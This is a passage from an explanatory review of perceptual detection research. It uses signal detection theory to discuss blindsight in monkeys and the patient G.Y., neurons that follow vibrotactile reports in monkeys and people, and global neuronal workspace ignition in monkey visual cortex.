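Yoshida and Isa therefore measured the whole ROC. They shifted the monkeys' criterion by changing how often a spot appeared, in blocks of more than 100 trials. The more often spots appeared, the less evidence the monkeys needed to look for one rather than hold still. They excluded the first 20 trials of each block because the monkeys were still adjusting. The ROC for the affected field was asymmetric, which indicated that the signal and noise distributions had different widths, so they used Da instead of d′. They divided forced-choice sensitivity by √2 to make it comparable.

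They did the same with faint spots in the normal field, at a contrast of 0.05 instead of 0.7, over 1,811 trials for monkey T and 2,660 for monkey A. In the table, Z is the gap relative to its statistical uncertainty, and a positive value means sensitivity was higher in forced choice. The bias figure is for blocks in which half the trials had a spot. A bias of zero is best, and a negative value means the monkey was too ready to answer "yes".

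| | Monkey T | Monkey A |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in sensitivity, affected field | Z = 13.2 (p < 0.001) | Z = 8.9 (p < 0.001) |
| Gap in sensitivity, faint spots in normal field | Z = 0.5 (p = 0.28) | Z = −1.66 (p = 0.95) |
| Bias, affected field | −0.80 (p < 0.001) | −0.80 (p = 0.065) |
| Bias, faint spots in normal field | −0.35 (p = 0.20) | 0.01 (p = 0.50) |

Both monkeys had a large gap in the affected field and no significant gap for faint spots in the normal field.

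The normal-field condition matters because the √2 rule might not hold exactly for this task. For example, a spot in the yes/no task could appear in either of two places, so the monkey had two chances to mistake noise for a spot, which would lower its yes/no sensitivity. But the faint spots in the normal field could also appear in two places, and there the rule held. The control was not a perfect match, though, because monkey T found the faint spots less well than the affected-field spots in forced choice. Monkey A found both about equally well.

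Unlike G.Y., who was reluctant to answer "yes", the monkeys were too ready to, although for monkey A the bias falls just short of statistical significance. The monkeys' misses therefore can't be due to caution. Yoshida and Isa suggest that a person who answers "yes" is reporting an experience, while a monkey is choosing the response it expects to earn juice. G.Y.'s caution disappeared when Azzopardi and Cowey gave him instructions closer to the monkeys' task, telling him to answer "yes" if he saw something and otherwise to guess whether there had been a stimulus. Yoshida and Isa concede that the monkeys' bias could also come from the design, because "yes" was an eye movement and "no" was holding still.

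### A criterion that moves

A gap in sensitivity shows that the subject's yes/no answers made worse use of the stimulus than its forced choices did. The natural explanation is that some of the information is unconscious and only reaches forced choices. In 2001 Azzopardi and Cowey proposed another explanation, which Phillips adopts. The formulas assume that the criterion is constant. If it varies from trial to trial, it affects the answers in the same way as noisier internal signals would, and the calculated yes/no sensitivity is too low. If the criterion varies as much as the signals do, d′ falls by a factor of √2, or almost 30%. Forced choice doesn't need a criterion, so it is unaffected, and a gap could appear even if both kinds of answer relied on the same signal.

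Azzopardi and Cowey found some evidence that G.Y.'s criterion was unsteady, since his answer on one trial influenced his answer on the next. Phillips explains why this might happen only with static stimuli. People keep their criterion steady by drawing on past experience of similar stimuli. In everyday life, G.Y. may make some use of movement in his blind field, but he makes no use of static things there, so he has little experience of them to draw on.

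Michel and Lau reply that there is no evidence that patients use movement in the blind field in everyday life either. They suggest that the criterion shifts because the patient has no experience of the stimulus. Someone who sees the stimulus can answer "yes" whenever they see it, which keeps the criterion steady, but someone who experiences nothing has to work out how readily to guess and may keep changing their mind. On this view, G.Y.'s criterion is steady for moving stimuli because he is sometimes aware of them. Both accounts fit his data, so a shifting criterion doesn't show whether he is conscious of static stimuli.

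Phillips's explanation fits the monkeys less well. By the time of the main tests, they had been looking for static spots in the affected field for more than a year, so they had plenty of recent experience to draw on. However, Yoshida and Isa did not test whether the criterion moved within a block, so that remains possible.

### Phillips's case for degraded conscious vision

Phillips thinks blindsight patients have a single visual signal that is conscious whenever it guides their choices, and that they deny being aware of it because it is so unlike ordinary sight. He would start from this assumption because it uses only a signal and a criterion, which any theory of visual decisions needs, whereas the orthodox view adds a second, unconscious signal.

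If Phillips is right, patients should admit to some awareness when something lowers their criterion. He cites an experiment by Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth in which G.Y. was told to press a button whenever he saw a bright white spot. G.Y. hardly ever pressed it for spots in his blind field. When told to press if he was *aware* of something, he responded to spots across large parts of the same region. Another patient, E.Y., said that a light he could reach for looked "like nothing at all". G.Y. has compared moving stimuli to a black shadow on a black background, and once said that his awareness score for a faint stimulus should be "minus one or minus two". Phillips argues that unawareness does not come in degrees, so some of what G.Y. calls unawareness must be very dim awareness.

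According to Phillips, these experiences lack most of the content of ordinary vision. G.Y. could tell a red patch from a green one almost perfectly, but not when the patch had appeared while his eyes were closed. He seems to have been responding to a sudden change rather than to the colour. Phillips suggests that patients experience a place as standing out from its surroundings, without any definite colour, shape or brightness, and are understandably reluctant to call that seeing. G.Y. also has reasons to keep answering "no". He has thought of himself as blind on that side since he was eight, and laboratories fly him around the world because his vision is supposed to be unconscious.

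The same reasoning applies to an experiment that seemed to avoid the problem of reports. Navindra Persaud and Cowey asked G.Y. to name which of two places a striped patch did *not* appear in. As the contrast rose, he did better in his sighted field but made more mistakes in his blind field. At high contrast in the blind field, he chose the patch's actual location 62% of the time, almost as often as when he was supposed to choose it (64%). Persaud and Cowey inferred that he was not conscious of the patch, since otherwise he would have avoided it. Phillips replies that G.Y. may have chosen the place with the stronger signal unless he was sure that he had seen the patch, in which case he switched. With a very strict criterion, he would rarely switch. This strategy is possible but strange for someone who was dimly aware of the patch and had been told to avoid it.

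### Michel and Lau's reply

Michel and Lau accept that some patients are aware of some stimuli. They think the orthodox view requires only some cases in which awareness falls well short of performance. They think the best candidates are G.Y.'s responses to static, low-contrast stimuli. Persaud and colleagues weakened the stimuli in his sighted field until he was equally accurate in both fields. He reported awareness on 43% of trials in the sighted field and 3% in the blind field. He was equally willing to bet on his answers in both fields, so Michel and Lau think general caution can't explain the difference.

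Phillips says that equal accuracy does not imply equal experience. A colour-blind driver can tell what a traffic light means from the position of the lamp, and someone who can't recognise shapes can tell from its colour, though they see different things. G.Y. might likewise apply a stricter criterion to the odd impressions in his blind field. Michel and Lau doubt this. Experiments on normal observers suggest that people find it difficult to use different criteria for stimuli in different places. G.Y.'s reports also change when the experimenter moves the same stimulus to another part of his blind field, in ways that his performance does not match.

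They also argue that a vague sense of something happening can't explain how patients discriminate one feature from another. To say which way a spot moved, a patient needs information about its direction, which an experience without direction doesn't supply. This argument is good for discrimination but much weaker for detection. A monkey that looks at one of two places only needs to know which place stood out, and Phillips thinks blindsight patients experience exactly that.

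The deeper disagreement is about the criterion. Phillips treats it as a response criterion, which governs what people say about an experience they already have. Michel and Lau think there may also be a perceptual criterion, a level the sensory signal must reach before there is any experience. They point out that neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire when there is no elephant, yet people don't have faint elephant experiences as a result. On this view, damage to V1 might leave a signal strong enough to guide choices but below the perceptual criterion.

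They cite perceptual illusions as evidence for this second criterion. In one, two discs move towards each other and pass through each other, but appear to bounce apart if there is a click when they meet. The click changes c and not d′, yet it seems to change what people see. Experiments on brain activity, mostly on neurons in visual areas, provide similar evidence. The effects of the fines and the attention-drawing dot in the faint-patch experiment described earlier also suggest that some shifts in "yes" answers reflect a change in appearance and others do not. *Who's afraid of response bias?* warns that trying to remove every criterion effect can mislead researchers, because the effects may be part of what they want to study.

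Phillips doubts that a perceptual criterion exists. He thinks it brings back the fixed sensory threshold that signal detection theory replaced. He also argues that changes in instructions and answer options are more likely to change what patients say than what they see. Michel and Lau respond by asking what evidence could show that awareness differed between two conditions with equal sensitivity. No evidence could if every criterion effect is defined as an effect on the response. I think they are right, since a theory that rules out blindsight by definition gains no support from the data on G.Y.

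### Where on the scale seeing begins

Later exchanges have mostly moved from the data to the burden of proof. Phillips (2021), in *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis*, argues that researchers should assume all perception is conscious until evidence shows otherwise. *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception* examines the sceptics' argument from biased reports and admits that experiments controlling for bias have produced results unfavourable to the case for unconscious perception. *Better methods won't achieve consensus* concludes that improved measures won't settle the dispute over blindsight until researchers agree on how bias and sensitivity relate to consciousness.

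A related dispute concerns matching performance, as Persaud's team did with G.Y. *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* compares this to testing whether height helps people in basketball. It makes sense to control for skin colour, but not for bone length, because taller people simply are people with longer bones. If being conscious of a stimulus simply is having a strong signal, then matching signal strength removes the thing under study. Michel and Lau answer that signal strength and consciousness dissociate in blindsight. This reply is too simple according to the essay, and it can't persuade Phillips, who denies that they dissociate there.

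Signal detection theory can't resolve this, because it doesn't specify where on its scale experience begins. The observer with a d′ of 1.06 answers "yes" when the signal is more than 2.05 standard deviations above the average for blank trials. If experience begins at that point, the observer sees something on 16% of stimulus trials and 2% of blank trials, and every answer is an accurate report. If it begins at 0.5, they see something on 71% of stimulus trials and 31% of blank trials, and most of their misses are stimuli that they saw but didn't report. If it begins at 3, they see something on fewer than 3% of stimulus trials, and most of their hits are guesses. The hit rate, the false-alarm rate, d′ and c are the same in all three cases.

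Moving the criterion does not reveal where experience begins. If a larger reward for hits lowers the cut-off from 2.05 to 1, the observer answers "yes" more often, but the point at which experience begins may or may not have moved with it. A person can at least try to describe whether their experience changed. A monkey's cut-off depends on its training and juice rewards, and does not show where, or whether, the monkey begins to see.

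## Touch detection in monkeys and neurons that follow the answer

Signal detection theory describes an internal signal that nobody observes. In monkeys, researchers can record from neurons that might carry this signal and look for where in the brain activity stops following the stimulus and starts following the animal's answer. Victor de Lafuente and his supervisor Ranulfo Romo did this for touch at the National Autonomous University of Mexico.

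Touch suits these experiments because its pathway through the nervous system is well known. A vibration on the skin deforms receptors whose nerve fibres run up the spinal cord to the brainstem. From there the signals pass through the thalamus to the primary somatosensory cortex (S1), a strip near the top of the brain, then to other areas of the parietal lobe, and finally to the premotor areas of the frontal lobe, which help to plan movements. Random variation can enter at every step, and variation at any step might determine whether the animal notices a weak vibration.

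### The vibration task

De Lafuente Flores's doctoral thesis, *Correlatos neuronales de la detección de estímulos vibrotáctiles* (2006), describes how he and Romo trained two rhesus monkeys. A probe touched one of the monkey's fingertips. On some trials it vibrated, with an amplitude that ranged from obvious to barely noticeable, and on the others it stayed still. The monkey waited three seconds and then pressed a button for "present" or a button for "absent". Correct answers earned a treat.

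Earlier work gave some reason to expect the difference between hits and misses to arise early in the pathway from skin to cortex. Roland Johansson and Åke Vallbo had recorded from single nerve fibres in people's hands and proposed that one impulse in one fibre was enough for a person to feel a slight dent in the skin. If the cortex has such direct access to the fibres, a monkey might miss a vibration simply because the fibres, or the first cortical neurons they reach, responded too weakly.

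### Neurons that follow the vibration and neurons that follow the answer

De Lafuente and Romo tested this in a 2005 study in *Nature Neuroscience*, "Neural correlates of subjective sensory experience". They began with S1, where the number of impulses a neuron fired rose linearly with the amplitude of the vibration. For each neuron, they set a cut-off on the number of impulses, counted every trial above it as a "yes" and plotted the percentage of "yes" trials against amplitude. These curves nearly matched those of the monkeys, so S1 neurons carried enough information to account for how well the monkeys did overall.

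They did not account for the answers on particular trials. The measure for this is choice probability. The experimenter takes all trials with the same vibration, separates those answered "present" from those answered "absent", and asks how often a randomly chosen "present" trial has more impulses than a randomly chosen "absent" one. A neuron unrelated to the answer scores 0.5 and a neuron that gives it away every time scores 1. If the impulse counts in the two groups form bell curves of equal width, with centres δ standard deviations apart, then

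choice probability = Φ(δ/√2)

The forced-choice formula applies here too, because both calculations give the probability that a random draw from one distribution is larger than one from the other. A choice probability of 0.7 means that the centres of the two distributions are about 0.74 standard deviations apart. In S1, variation in firing predicted the monkeys' answers no better than chance.

In the medial premotor cortex, on the inner side of the frontal lobe, neurons' firing instead depended only weakly on amplitude and closely followed the answer. According to *Turning Sensation into Perception* (2005), a release from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which supported Romo, these neurons responded in an all-or-none manner, firing when the monkey answered "present" and staying quiet when it answered "absent", even if the probe had vibrated. The thesis reports that their activity predicted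 the answer on more than 70% of trials, including many false alarms, when the probe had not moved.

De Lafuente Flores considers the false alarms especially useful, since a percept on such a trial could only have come from the brain's own activity. But the monkey may have felt a phantom vibration, or felt no vibration and guessed. A neuron that helps choose the answer would fire in both cases.

The contrast between the two areas led Romo to conclude, "I think that we do not feel with our sensory cortices." The S1 result is weaker support for this than it seems, because a decision could rest entirely on S1 even if single S1 neurons barely predicted it. Suppose the monkey's answer depended only on the summed activity of 100 S1 neurons, each varying independently. Each neuron would have a correlation of only 0.1 with the sum (1/√100), and its choice probability would be about 0.55. With 1,000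 neurons, the choice probability would be about 0.51, which is very hard to tell from chance.

De Lafuente Flores acknowledges that the weak link fits a decision pooled from many independent neurons. He nevertheless thinks that recording every relevant neuron in S1 would not predict every answer, because memory, attention and expectation also affect the answers. That is plausible, but he bases it on other studies and did not record the whole population.

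Romo's group had earlier stimulated S1 with small currents, and de Lafuente Flores accepts that such experiments show a causal link between S1 activity and perception. Yet animals with damage to somatosensory cortex can still detect touch, though they need stronger stimuli. As with the monkeys that located lights without V1, it is unclear whether these animals feel what they detect.

### The visual cue and the frontal current

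Medial premotor neurons sit in a region that helps to plan movements, so they might have been helping the monkey to choose a button. To check, the experimenters ran trials in which a visual cue at the start told the monkey which button would earn the reward. The probe still vibrated on the finger, but the monkey no longer needed the vibration to choose. The neurons responded to it in the same way as before.

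This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that the neurons fire only when the animal is turning a vibration into a choice of button. It gives less support to a link between the neurons and feeling. In the control trials the monkey chose the button by following the cue, so its choice did not show whether it had felt a weak vibration. The experimenters therefore could not tell whether the neurons still followed what the monkey noticed or only what the probe did. The monkeys had also spent a long time learning to press one particular button after a vibration, and a habit that strong could activate premotor neurons even when the cue made the vibration irrelevant.

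In the second test, the experimenters activated medial premotor neurons by passing weak currents through an electrode. The monkeys became more likely to answer "present", whether or not the probe was vibrating, so the activity can influence the answer.

De Lafuente Flores considers three possibilities for what the current made the monkeys feel, if anything. It might have produced a sensation on the finger, perhaps similar to the vibration. It might have acted directly on the circuits that choose the answer. Or it might have produced some other sensation that the monkeys learned to use as a hint. He gives a reason to doubt the last possibility: the current came both on trials with a vibration and on trials without one, so such a hint would not have helped the monkeys earn treats.

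He argues against the decision account on the grounds that a current acting on decision circuits should sometimes have made "absent" answers more likely, and it never did. His own recordings weaken this argument. He found no neurons that increased their firing when the monkey chose "absent", and he suggests that "absent" is the default answer from the start of the trial unless something overturns it. If so, extra activity in a decision circuit would also mostly push towards "present". Some neurons were active from the start and fell quiet when the monkey detected a vibration, and stimulating those alone might have favoured "absent". But a current excites whatever neurons lie near the electrode, and nothing in the thesis indicates that it excited only these.

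Signal detection theory cannot separate the accounts either. Suppose the current adds a fixed amount, a, to the internal signal on every trial, as a phantom vibration might. Both z(hit rate) and z(false-alarm rate) then rise by a, so d′ stays the same and c falls by a. Lowering the cut-off by a has the same effect. The monkey would therefore give the same answers whether the current made it feel more vibrations or made it readier to report them.

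### From parietal to frontal cortex

S1 and the medial premotor cortex lie at opposite ends of the route. In a second study, de Lafuente and Romo (2006), in *Neural correlate of subjective sensory experience gradually builds up across cortical areas*, recorded single neurons in the areas between them during the same task. For each area they plotted how well the neurons predicted the monkey's answer against how soon after the vibration they began to respond. The later the response, the stronger the link with the answer. The thesis gives the order:

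1. areas 1 and 3b, the parts of S1 where the responses began
2. area 2, also in S1
3. the secondary somatosensory cortex (S2) and area 5, both in the parietal lobe
4. the ventral and dorsal premotor cortex
5. the medial premotor cortex and the primary motor cortex, which sends movement commands to the body

In the simplest reading of signal detection theory, one stage represents the stimulus and another compares it with a cut-off. The recordings showed no single step at which the first kind of activity gave way to the second. From S2 onwards, some neurons also reduced their firing in response to the vibration, and in the frontal areas some kept firing throughout the three-second wait. De Lafuente Flores concludes that perception does not happen in any one area, which is hard to reconcile with Romo's earlier remark placing it in the frontal lobe.

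The gradual increase alone does not show that the activity is perceptual. A signal that is becoming a button press should also follow the answer more closely with each step, and the match is closest next to the primary motor cortex, where a movement signal should end up. Brain imaging in people places the change somewhat earlier. In *Neocortical correlates of vibrotactile detection in humans*, Moore, Crosier and colleagues (2013) found that activity in S2 on both sides of the brain was the best correlate of detecting a threshold vibration, and that it was stronger on hits than on misses in every participant. Imaging averages over many neurons, so it can pick up a small shared difference that is hard to see in single neurons. In vision, the evidence about the primary cortex is mixed, since some recordings there do differ between hits and misses.

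### Activity before the vibration

Some of the neural activity that correlates with the monkey's answer begins before the stimulus. Medial premotor neurons began to fire before the stimulus reached the fingertip, which Romo attributed to the monkey expecting it. Carnevale, de Lafuente and colleagues, in *Internal signal correlates neural populations and biases perceptual decision reports*, analysed frontal neurons in the vibration task and found that the state of the network before the stimulus strongly affected the monkey's answer.

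They point out that in this task the animal often can't tell when a stimulus begins, or whether there is one at all, so it can't wait for the onset before it starts weighing evidence. If its frontal neurons are already partly active when a weak vibration arrives, it may need less evidence to answer "present", which in signal detection terms means a lower criterion on that trial. This is a possible physical basis, in healthy monkeys, for the wandering criterion that Azzopardi and Cowey proposed for the blindsight patient G.Y. It also helps to explain false alarms. And it means that some of the difference between hits and misses reflects the state of the brain before the stimulus, which can make a percept more likely without being part of it.

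### People who can say what they felt

People can do the same task after a sentence of instruction, so the link between their answer and what they feel does not depend on rewards. In *Evidence accumulation relates to perceptual consciousness and monitoring*, Pereira, Megevand and colleagues (2021) used an array of fine electrodes to record 368 probable single neurons in one patient's posterior parietal cortex. The patient received weak vibrations on the right wrist.

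In the first experiment, the patient pressed a key with the left hand on feeling a vibration. The patient responded to 41% of the vibrations, after 0.71 seconds on average. Of 186 neurons, 81 fired differently on hits and misses. Fourteen of these ramped up before the key press, with faster ramps accompanying faster responses. Six neurons fired more on misses than on hits. De Lafuente Flores found no such "absent" neurons in his monkeys' frontal cortex, but recordings from one person's parietal cortex are a poor basis for comparing species.

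The patient pressed the key only on hits, so hits also involved a movement. In the second experiment, the patient therefore waited at least a second, then answered aloud and rated confidence as high, medium or low. Of 86 neurons, 17 responded to a combination of detection and confidence, firing most for vibrations the patient was sure of having felt. Only one neuron distinguished hits from misses regardless of confidence, no more than expected by chance. Using all 86 neurons together, the team could separate hits from misses with a score of up to 0.88 at high confidence and 0.63 at low confidence, on the same scale as choice probability.

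Among the vibrations the patient felt, the neurons' activity varied with how sure the patient was. A yes/no answer hides this variation. The activity may have followed how vivid the vibration felt, or how good the evidence was for saying "yes". Confidence ratings don't show which, because people are usually surer of what they feel more vividly.

In the third experiment, the patient had no task and let their mind wander while vibrations arrived at between half and five times the threshold intensity. Fourteen of 96 neurons fired more for stronger vibrations, and Pereira and colleagues take this as evidence that their earlier results did not merely reflect the act of reporting. This evidence is incomplete, because S1 neurons in the monkeys also fired more for stronger vibrations, yet their firing was unrelated to whether the monkey answered "present". Firing that follows a stimulus's intensity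 does not necessarily follow whether someone feels it. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* makes a similar point about designs in which the stimulus changes between conditions, and recommends interpreting their results only alongside a condition with reports and a constant stimulus.

To explain how the answers arise, the team built a model and fitted it to data from 18 healthy volunteers, who did a similar task while their brain waves were recorded from the scalp. In the model, a running total of evidence starts before the vibration, drifts at random and constantly leaks back towards zero. The vibration briefly pushes the total up. If the total reaches a fixed bound within the three-second window, the model counts the stimulus as perceived, and otherwise as missed. Confidence is the distance between the total's highest point and the bound, so a total that goes far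 past the bound produces a confident "yes", and one that almost reaches it produces an unsure "no".

The model reproduced both the answers and the brain recordings. It is in effect signal detection theory spread over time, with the highest total as the internal signal and the bound as the cut-off. Like that theory, it leaves open where on the scale experience begins, because the modellers assumed that a person feels the vibration when the total reaches the bound.

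Deeper structures also respond differently to felt and missed vibrations. Patients having electrodes implanted for deep brain stimulation stay awake for part of the operation while neurosurgeons record from single neurons to find the right spot. During 36 such operations, patients did a similar task and answered aloud after a delay. The behavioural data were good enough to compare hits and misses for 35 neurons, and eight of these, in the thalamus and the subthalamic nucleus, fired differently on the two. The difference appeared about 160 milliseconds after the vibration began, far earlier than the peak of the parietal signal, and lasted less than a tenth of a second. Only eight neurons showed the difference, and the patients answered "yes" on 24% of blank trials. Still, the findings are evidence against the idea that neural activity first differs between felt and missed vibrations late in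 the cortex.

### Experience, decision or preparation

The premotor signal in the monkeys could be the neural basis of feeling the vibration, choosing an answer, or preparing to press a button. These are hard to distinguish because a monkey that feels a vibration decides on "present" and prepares to press a particular button within the same few seconds, following a fixed rule.

Preparation alone is the easiest explanation to argue against. The neurons still responded to the vibration when the cue told the monkey which button to press, allowing it to prepare in advance. The patient's data are also consistent with this, since parietal neurons distinguished hits from misses even when the patient had to wait and then answer aloud. Preparation may still account for part of the signal in the normal task, especially in neurons that fire throughout the wait.

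The possibility that these neurons encode a decision is much harder to rule out. A neuron that encoded the judgement "there was a vibration", with or without any feeling, would follow the answer on hits, misses and false alarms. It would come late in the sequence of areas, and activating it with a current would push answers towards "present". These are the main findings of both monkey studies. Such a neuron might also keep responding in the cue trials, if the animal went on registering vibrations out of habit. The thesis treats that control as evidence for perception, but an animal could judge whether its finger was vibrated without choosing between buttons.

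It is reasonable to suppose that the monkeys usually felt the vibrations they reported. The best argument for this is that people who do this kind of task say they felt the vibration when they correctly report one, and human neurons show a broadly similar pattern. This does not show that premotor neurons produce the feeling. In people, too, the judgment that a vibration occurred and the feeling of it go together on nearly every trial, so the neurons' activity could reflect either one.

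De Lafuente Flores proposes testing whether the frontal responses also appear in monkeys that have never learned the task. He suspects they would, because he thinks perceiving a stimulus requires frontal activity whatever the animal is doing. Untrained monkeys presumably feel vibrations on their fingers, so if they lacked the frontal responses, the responses in trained monkeys would seem to be a product of training. Finding the responses in untrained monkeys would strengthen the case that they reflect perception. But these monkeys have no way to answer "present" or "absent", so researchers couldn't check whether the neurons distinguished the vibrations the monkeys felt from those they missed.

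## How weak visual signals are lost or amplified in monkey cortex

The touch recordings showed that neural activity follows the monkey's answer more closely the further it is from the skin, but they did not show what happens to a weak signal that the monkey misses. Van Vugt and colleagues looked for where such signals disappear by recording at three levels of the visual system during the faint-circle task described earlier. They based the study on global neuronal workspace theory, which attributes the difference between a hit and a miss to a sudden event in higher areas of the cortex.

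### Ignition in the workspace theory

The theory, which Bernard Baars's work partly inspired, assumes that many specialised brain networks process information at the same time, all of them unconsciously. Information in one network becomes conscious when neurons with long-distance connections, many of them in the parietal and prefrontal cortex, pass it on to the others, so that the person can describe it or act on it. *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* lists three conditions that visual information has to meet:

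1. Neurons in the visual cortex must represent the specific features of what the person will see.
2. Their activity must be strong enough and last long enough to reach the parietal and prefrontal network.
3. Signals travelling up from the visual cortex and attentional signals travelling down to it must reinforce each other until neurons across the brain "ignite", meaning that their activity sustains itself.

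Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux described ignition using a computer simulation in their 2005 paper *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*. Every stimulus, however brief, set off a pulse of activity in the two simulated areas closest to the input. Only stimuli that lasted longer than a threshold duration caused ignition, in which activity spread to the two higher areas and sustained itself. Only part of the network became active during ignition. The ignited neurons all represented the same thing and suppressed neurons that represented something else.

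A toy example shows why self-sustaining activity creates a threshold. Suppose that activity in the higher areas fades by a fifth at every time step, but that whenever it is at 1 or above, the areas excite each other enough to add 0.5 per step. If a stimulus raises activity to 0.9, it falls to 0.72 after one step and 0.58 after two, and eventually fades to nothing. If a stimulus raises activity to 1.1, it grows to 1.38 and then 1.60, and keeps rising toward 2.5, where the gain of 0.5 equals the loss of a fifth. A small difference in initial activity around 1 therefore produces a large difference in final activity.

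Dehaene and Changeux speculated that this kind of amplification produces the S-shaped psychometric curve. But the curve is weak evidence for ignition, because signal detection theory predicts the same shape from ordinary noise and a fixed cut-off.

Signal detection theory doesn't explain where the noise comes from or what sets the cut-off. Van Vugt and colleagues proposed that the cut-off is the amount of activity needed for ignition, and that the noise comes partly from variation in how well signals travel up the cortex. A stimulus could then go unnoticed because too little of its signal arrives, or because the signal arrives but fails to trigger ignition, for instance when attention is elsewhere or another stimulus has just caused an ignition.

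### Where the signal disappears

The team recorded from V1, V4 (an area further along the visual pathway) and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe. They placed the circle in the neurons' receptive field, the patch of the visual field they respond to. Each electrode picked up the combined firing of the neurons around its tip.

Activity in V1, V4 and the prefrontal cortex was stronger on hits than on misses, even though the contrast was the same. For circles of intermediate difficulty, choice probability after the stimulus was 0.71 in V1 and V4 and 0.74 in the prefrontal cortex. In the touch experiments, by contrast, S1 neurons did not predict the monkeys' answers. As with brain imaging, pooling many neurons may account for part of the difference.

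To find where the signal was lost, the team calculated a miss fraction for each area:

miss fraction = (activity on misses ÷ activity on hits) × 100%

The analysis used activity from the first 300 milliseconds after the circle appeared. A miss fraction of 100% means that an area responded as strongly to circles the monkey missed as to circles it reported. If the fraction drops from one area to the next, missed circles lost more of their signal between the two areas than reported circles did.

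When the monkey missed a difficult circle, the response in V1 was 46% as strong as on a hit, and the response in V4 was 14% as strong. For easy circles, the figures were 83% in V4 and 22% in the prefrontal cortex. For intermediate circles, they were 62% and 33% in the same two areas. A very weak signal thus tends to fade early, while a stronger one usually passes through the visual cortex and fades later.

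The figures could arise without any area blocking the signal, though the word "loss" may suggest otherwise. The team sorted the trials by the monkey's answer. If V1 happens to respond weakly on some trials, the monkey will miss more circles on those trials, so the average response for misses will be low even though V1 has blocked nothing.

V1 and V4 responded at least as strongly to easy circles that the monkeys missed as to difficult ones that they reported. A fixed cut-off on the average response of these areas cannot explain this, so later processing must also affect what the monkeys report. In the prefrontal cortex, however, reported circles produced more activity than missed ones at every contrast.

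### Bypassing the eye

The blindsight experiments showed that visual signals can reach V4 without passing through V1, so these recordings could not prove that the signal faded between the two areas. The team therefore stimulated V1 directly with five brief pulses of current. This evokes a phosphene, an illusory spot of light, at the place in the visual field that the stimulated neurons represent. The monkeys reported the phosphene by looking there, and looked at a grey circle on trials without current.

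V4 responded much as it did to a real stimulus, and stronger currents produced stronger responses. The response was again larger on hits than on misses at every current. The miss fraction was 16% for difficult currents, 42% for intermediate ones and 83% for easy ones. The 16% and 83% figures are close to those for real circles.

Nothing appeared on the screen, so variation in the eye or the thalamus cannot explain why some of these signals faded. The current was identical on the hits and misses being compared, but V1 may have responded to it more strongly on some trials than on others. The experiment therefore places the variation somewhere between the electrode in V1 and the neurons in V4.

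### Bias and sensitivity before the stimulus

Some of the variation was present before the circle appeared. On blank trials that ended in a false alarm, neurons in all three areas fired slightly more than usual in the 300 milliseconds before a circle could have appeared. The team measured other signs of the monkey's state in this period, including its pupil size, the strength of several brain rhythms and how quickly it had looked at the fixation point to start the trial, a sign of motivation. Each sign alone predicted the monkey's answer poorly. Together they predicted hits and misses with a score of 0.58 or 0.59, on the same scale as choice probability.

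The team then looked for separate influences on bias and sensitivity, the two quantities in signal detection theory. They built one combination of signs, B, to predict false alarms. When B was high, all three areas fired more before the stimulus, including on trials with a circle, which the team had not used to build B. They built another combination, S, to tell hits from misses with as little effect on false alarms as possible. When S was high, the circle evoked a stronger response, especially in the higher areas.

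Suppose that the signal reaching the higher areas averages 0 on blank trials and 2 on circle trials, with a standard deviation of 1, and that ignition requires a signal of at least 2. The table shows the effects of a higher baseline that adds 0.5 to the signal on every trial, and of better transmission that raises only the circle's signal, to 2.5.

| | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 2% |
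| Higher baseline | 69% | 7% |
| Better transmission | 69% | 2% |

The higher baseline and better transmission produce the same hit rate and can be distinguished only by responses on blank trials. The higher baseline lowers the criterion by 0.5 and leaves d′ at 2, while better transmission raises d′ to 2.5.

The evidence that these influences are separate in the brain is weaker than the evidence that they exist. The team chose S so that it would barely affect false alarms, so the separation partly results from how they defined S. The combinations also leave most of the variation unexplained. Research on people supports the general idea that the brain's state just beforehand matters. Griffiths, Zaehle and colleagues reported in *Rhythmic interactions between the mediodorsal thalamus and prefrontal cortex* that these interactions preceded perception in six patients, whose thalamic activity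 they recorded during a visual detection task.

The B result also bears on Phillips's disagreement with Michel and Lau over whether a criterion can govern experience itself. If ignition makes a stimulus conscious, then a monkey with a high baseline would see more circles, including some that were not there. But the higher baseline might instead bring a planned eye movement closer to being triggered. As with the currents in the touch experiments, the monkey's answers can't distinguish between these two explanations.

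### A model of coupled noisy areas

Dehaene built a model to test whether ignition could produce this pattern. It has five parts, one for the lateral geniculate nucleus and four for V1, V4, the parietal cortex and the frontal cortex. A single number, x, stands for the activity of each part and changes as an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, which in its simplest form is

τ dx = (I − x) dt + σ dW

Here I is the input, τ sets how quickly activity moves towards the level of the input, and σ dW is a small random change at each moment. Without input, activity falls back to zero, with constant random fluctuations. Connections carry signals up from each area to the next and back down, and each area also excites itself. The parietal and frontal areas excite each other strongly, so activity above a certain level sustains itself, as in the toy example.

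On each simulated trial, the circle's signal passes through the areas in turn, with noise added at every stage. If it is strong enough to cause ignition when it reaches the frontal area, the trial counts as a "yes". Otherwise the activity dies away and the trial counts as a miss. The ignition threshold therefore acts like the cut-off in signal detection theory. On blank trials, noise alone sometimes causes ignition, which produces a false alarm. The model produced a realistic detection curve, and its weaker signals died out in lower areas than its stronger ones. After ignition, feedback slightly raised activity in the model's V1 and V4, as happened in the monkeys shortly before they answered.

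Averaged across trials, prefrontal activity in the monkeys rose gradually before a false alarm. The model can explain this even though each ignition is sudden, because ignition happens at a different moment on each trial. If ten trials each jump at a different time, their average climbs in ten small steps.

A gradual build-up of evidence, like the leaky running total that Pereira's team fitted to touch detection, would also give a rising average, so averages can't distinguish it from ignition. The model's success shows that ignition can explain the data, but not that it is necessary to explain them, since the modellers gave the parietal and frontal areas the strong connections that make ignition happen.

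### The eye movement problem

Van Vugt and colleagues recorded from prefrontal neurons that help to plan eye movements, and the monkeys answered "yes" by looking at the place those neurons represent. Activity that only prepared this eye movement could explain the main prefrontal findings, since it would be stronger on hits than on misses at every contrast, last until the eyes moved and also occur on false alarms. Despite the delay before the answer, the monkey could plan the movement as soon as the circle appeared. Experiments on crows avoid this problem by revealing which action means "present" only after the stimulus has gone.

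The team acknowledges the problem, and also says that the design does not separate the regions needed for experience from those needed for access and report. They required a report on every trial because they were studying reportability. They note that the activity of prefrontal neurons also tracks what a monkey perceives in experiments that require no report, which suggests that this activity reflects more than planning an answer.

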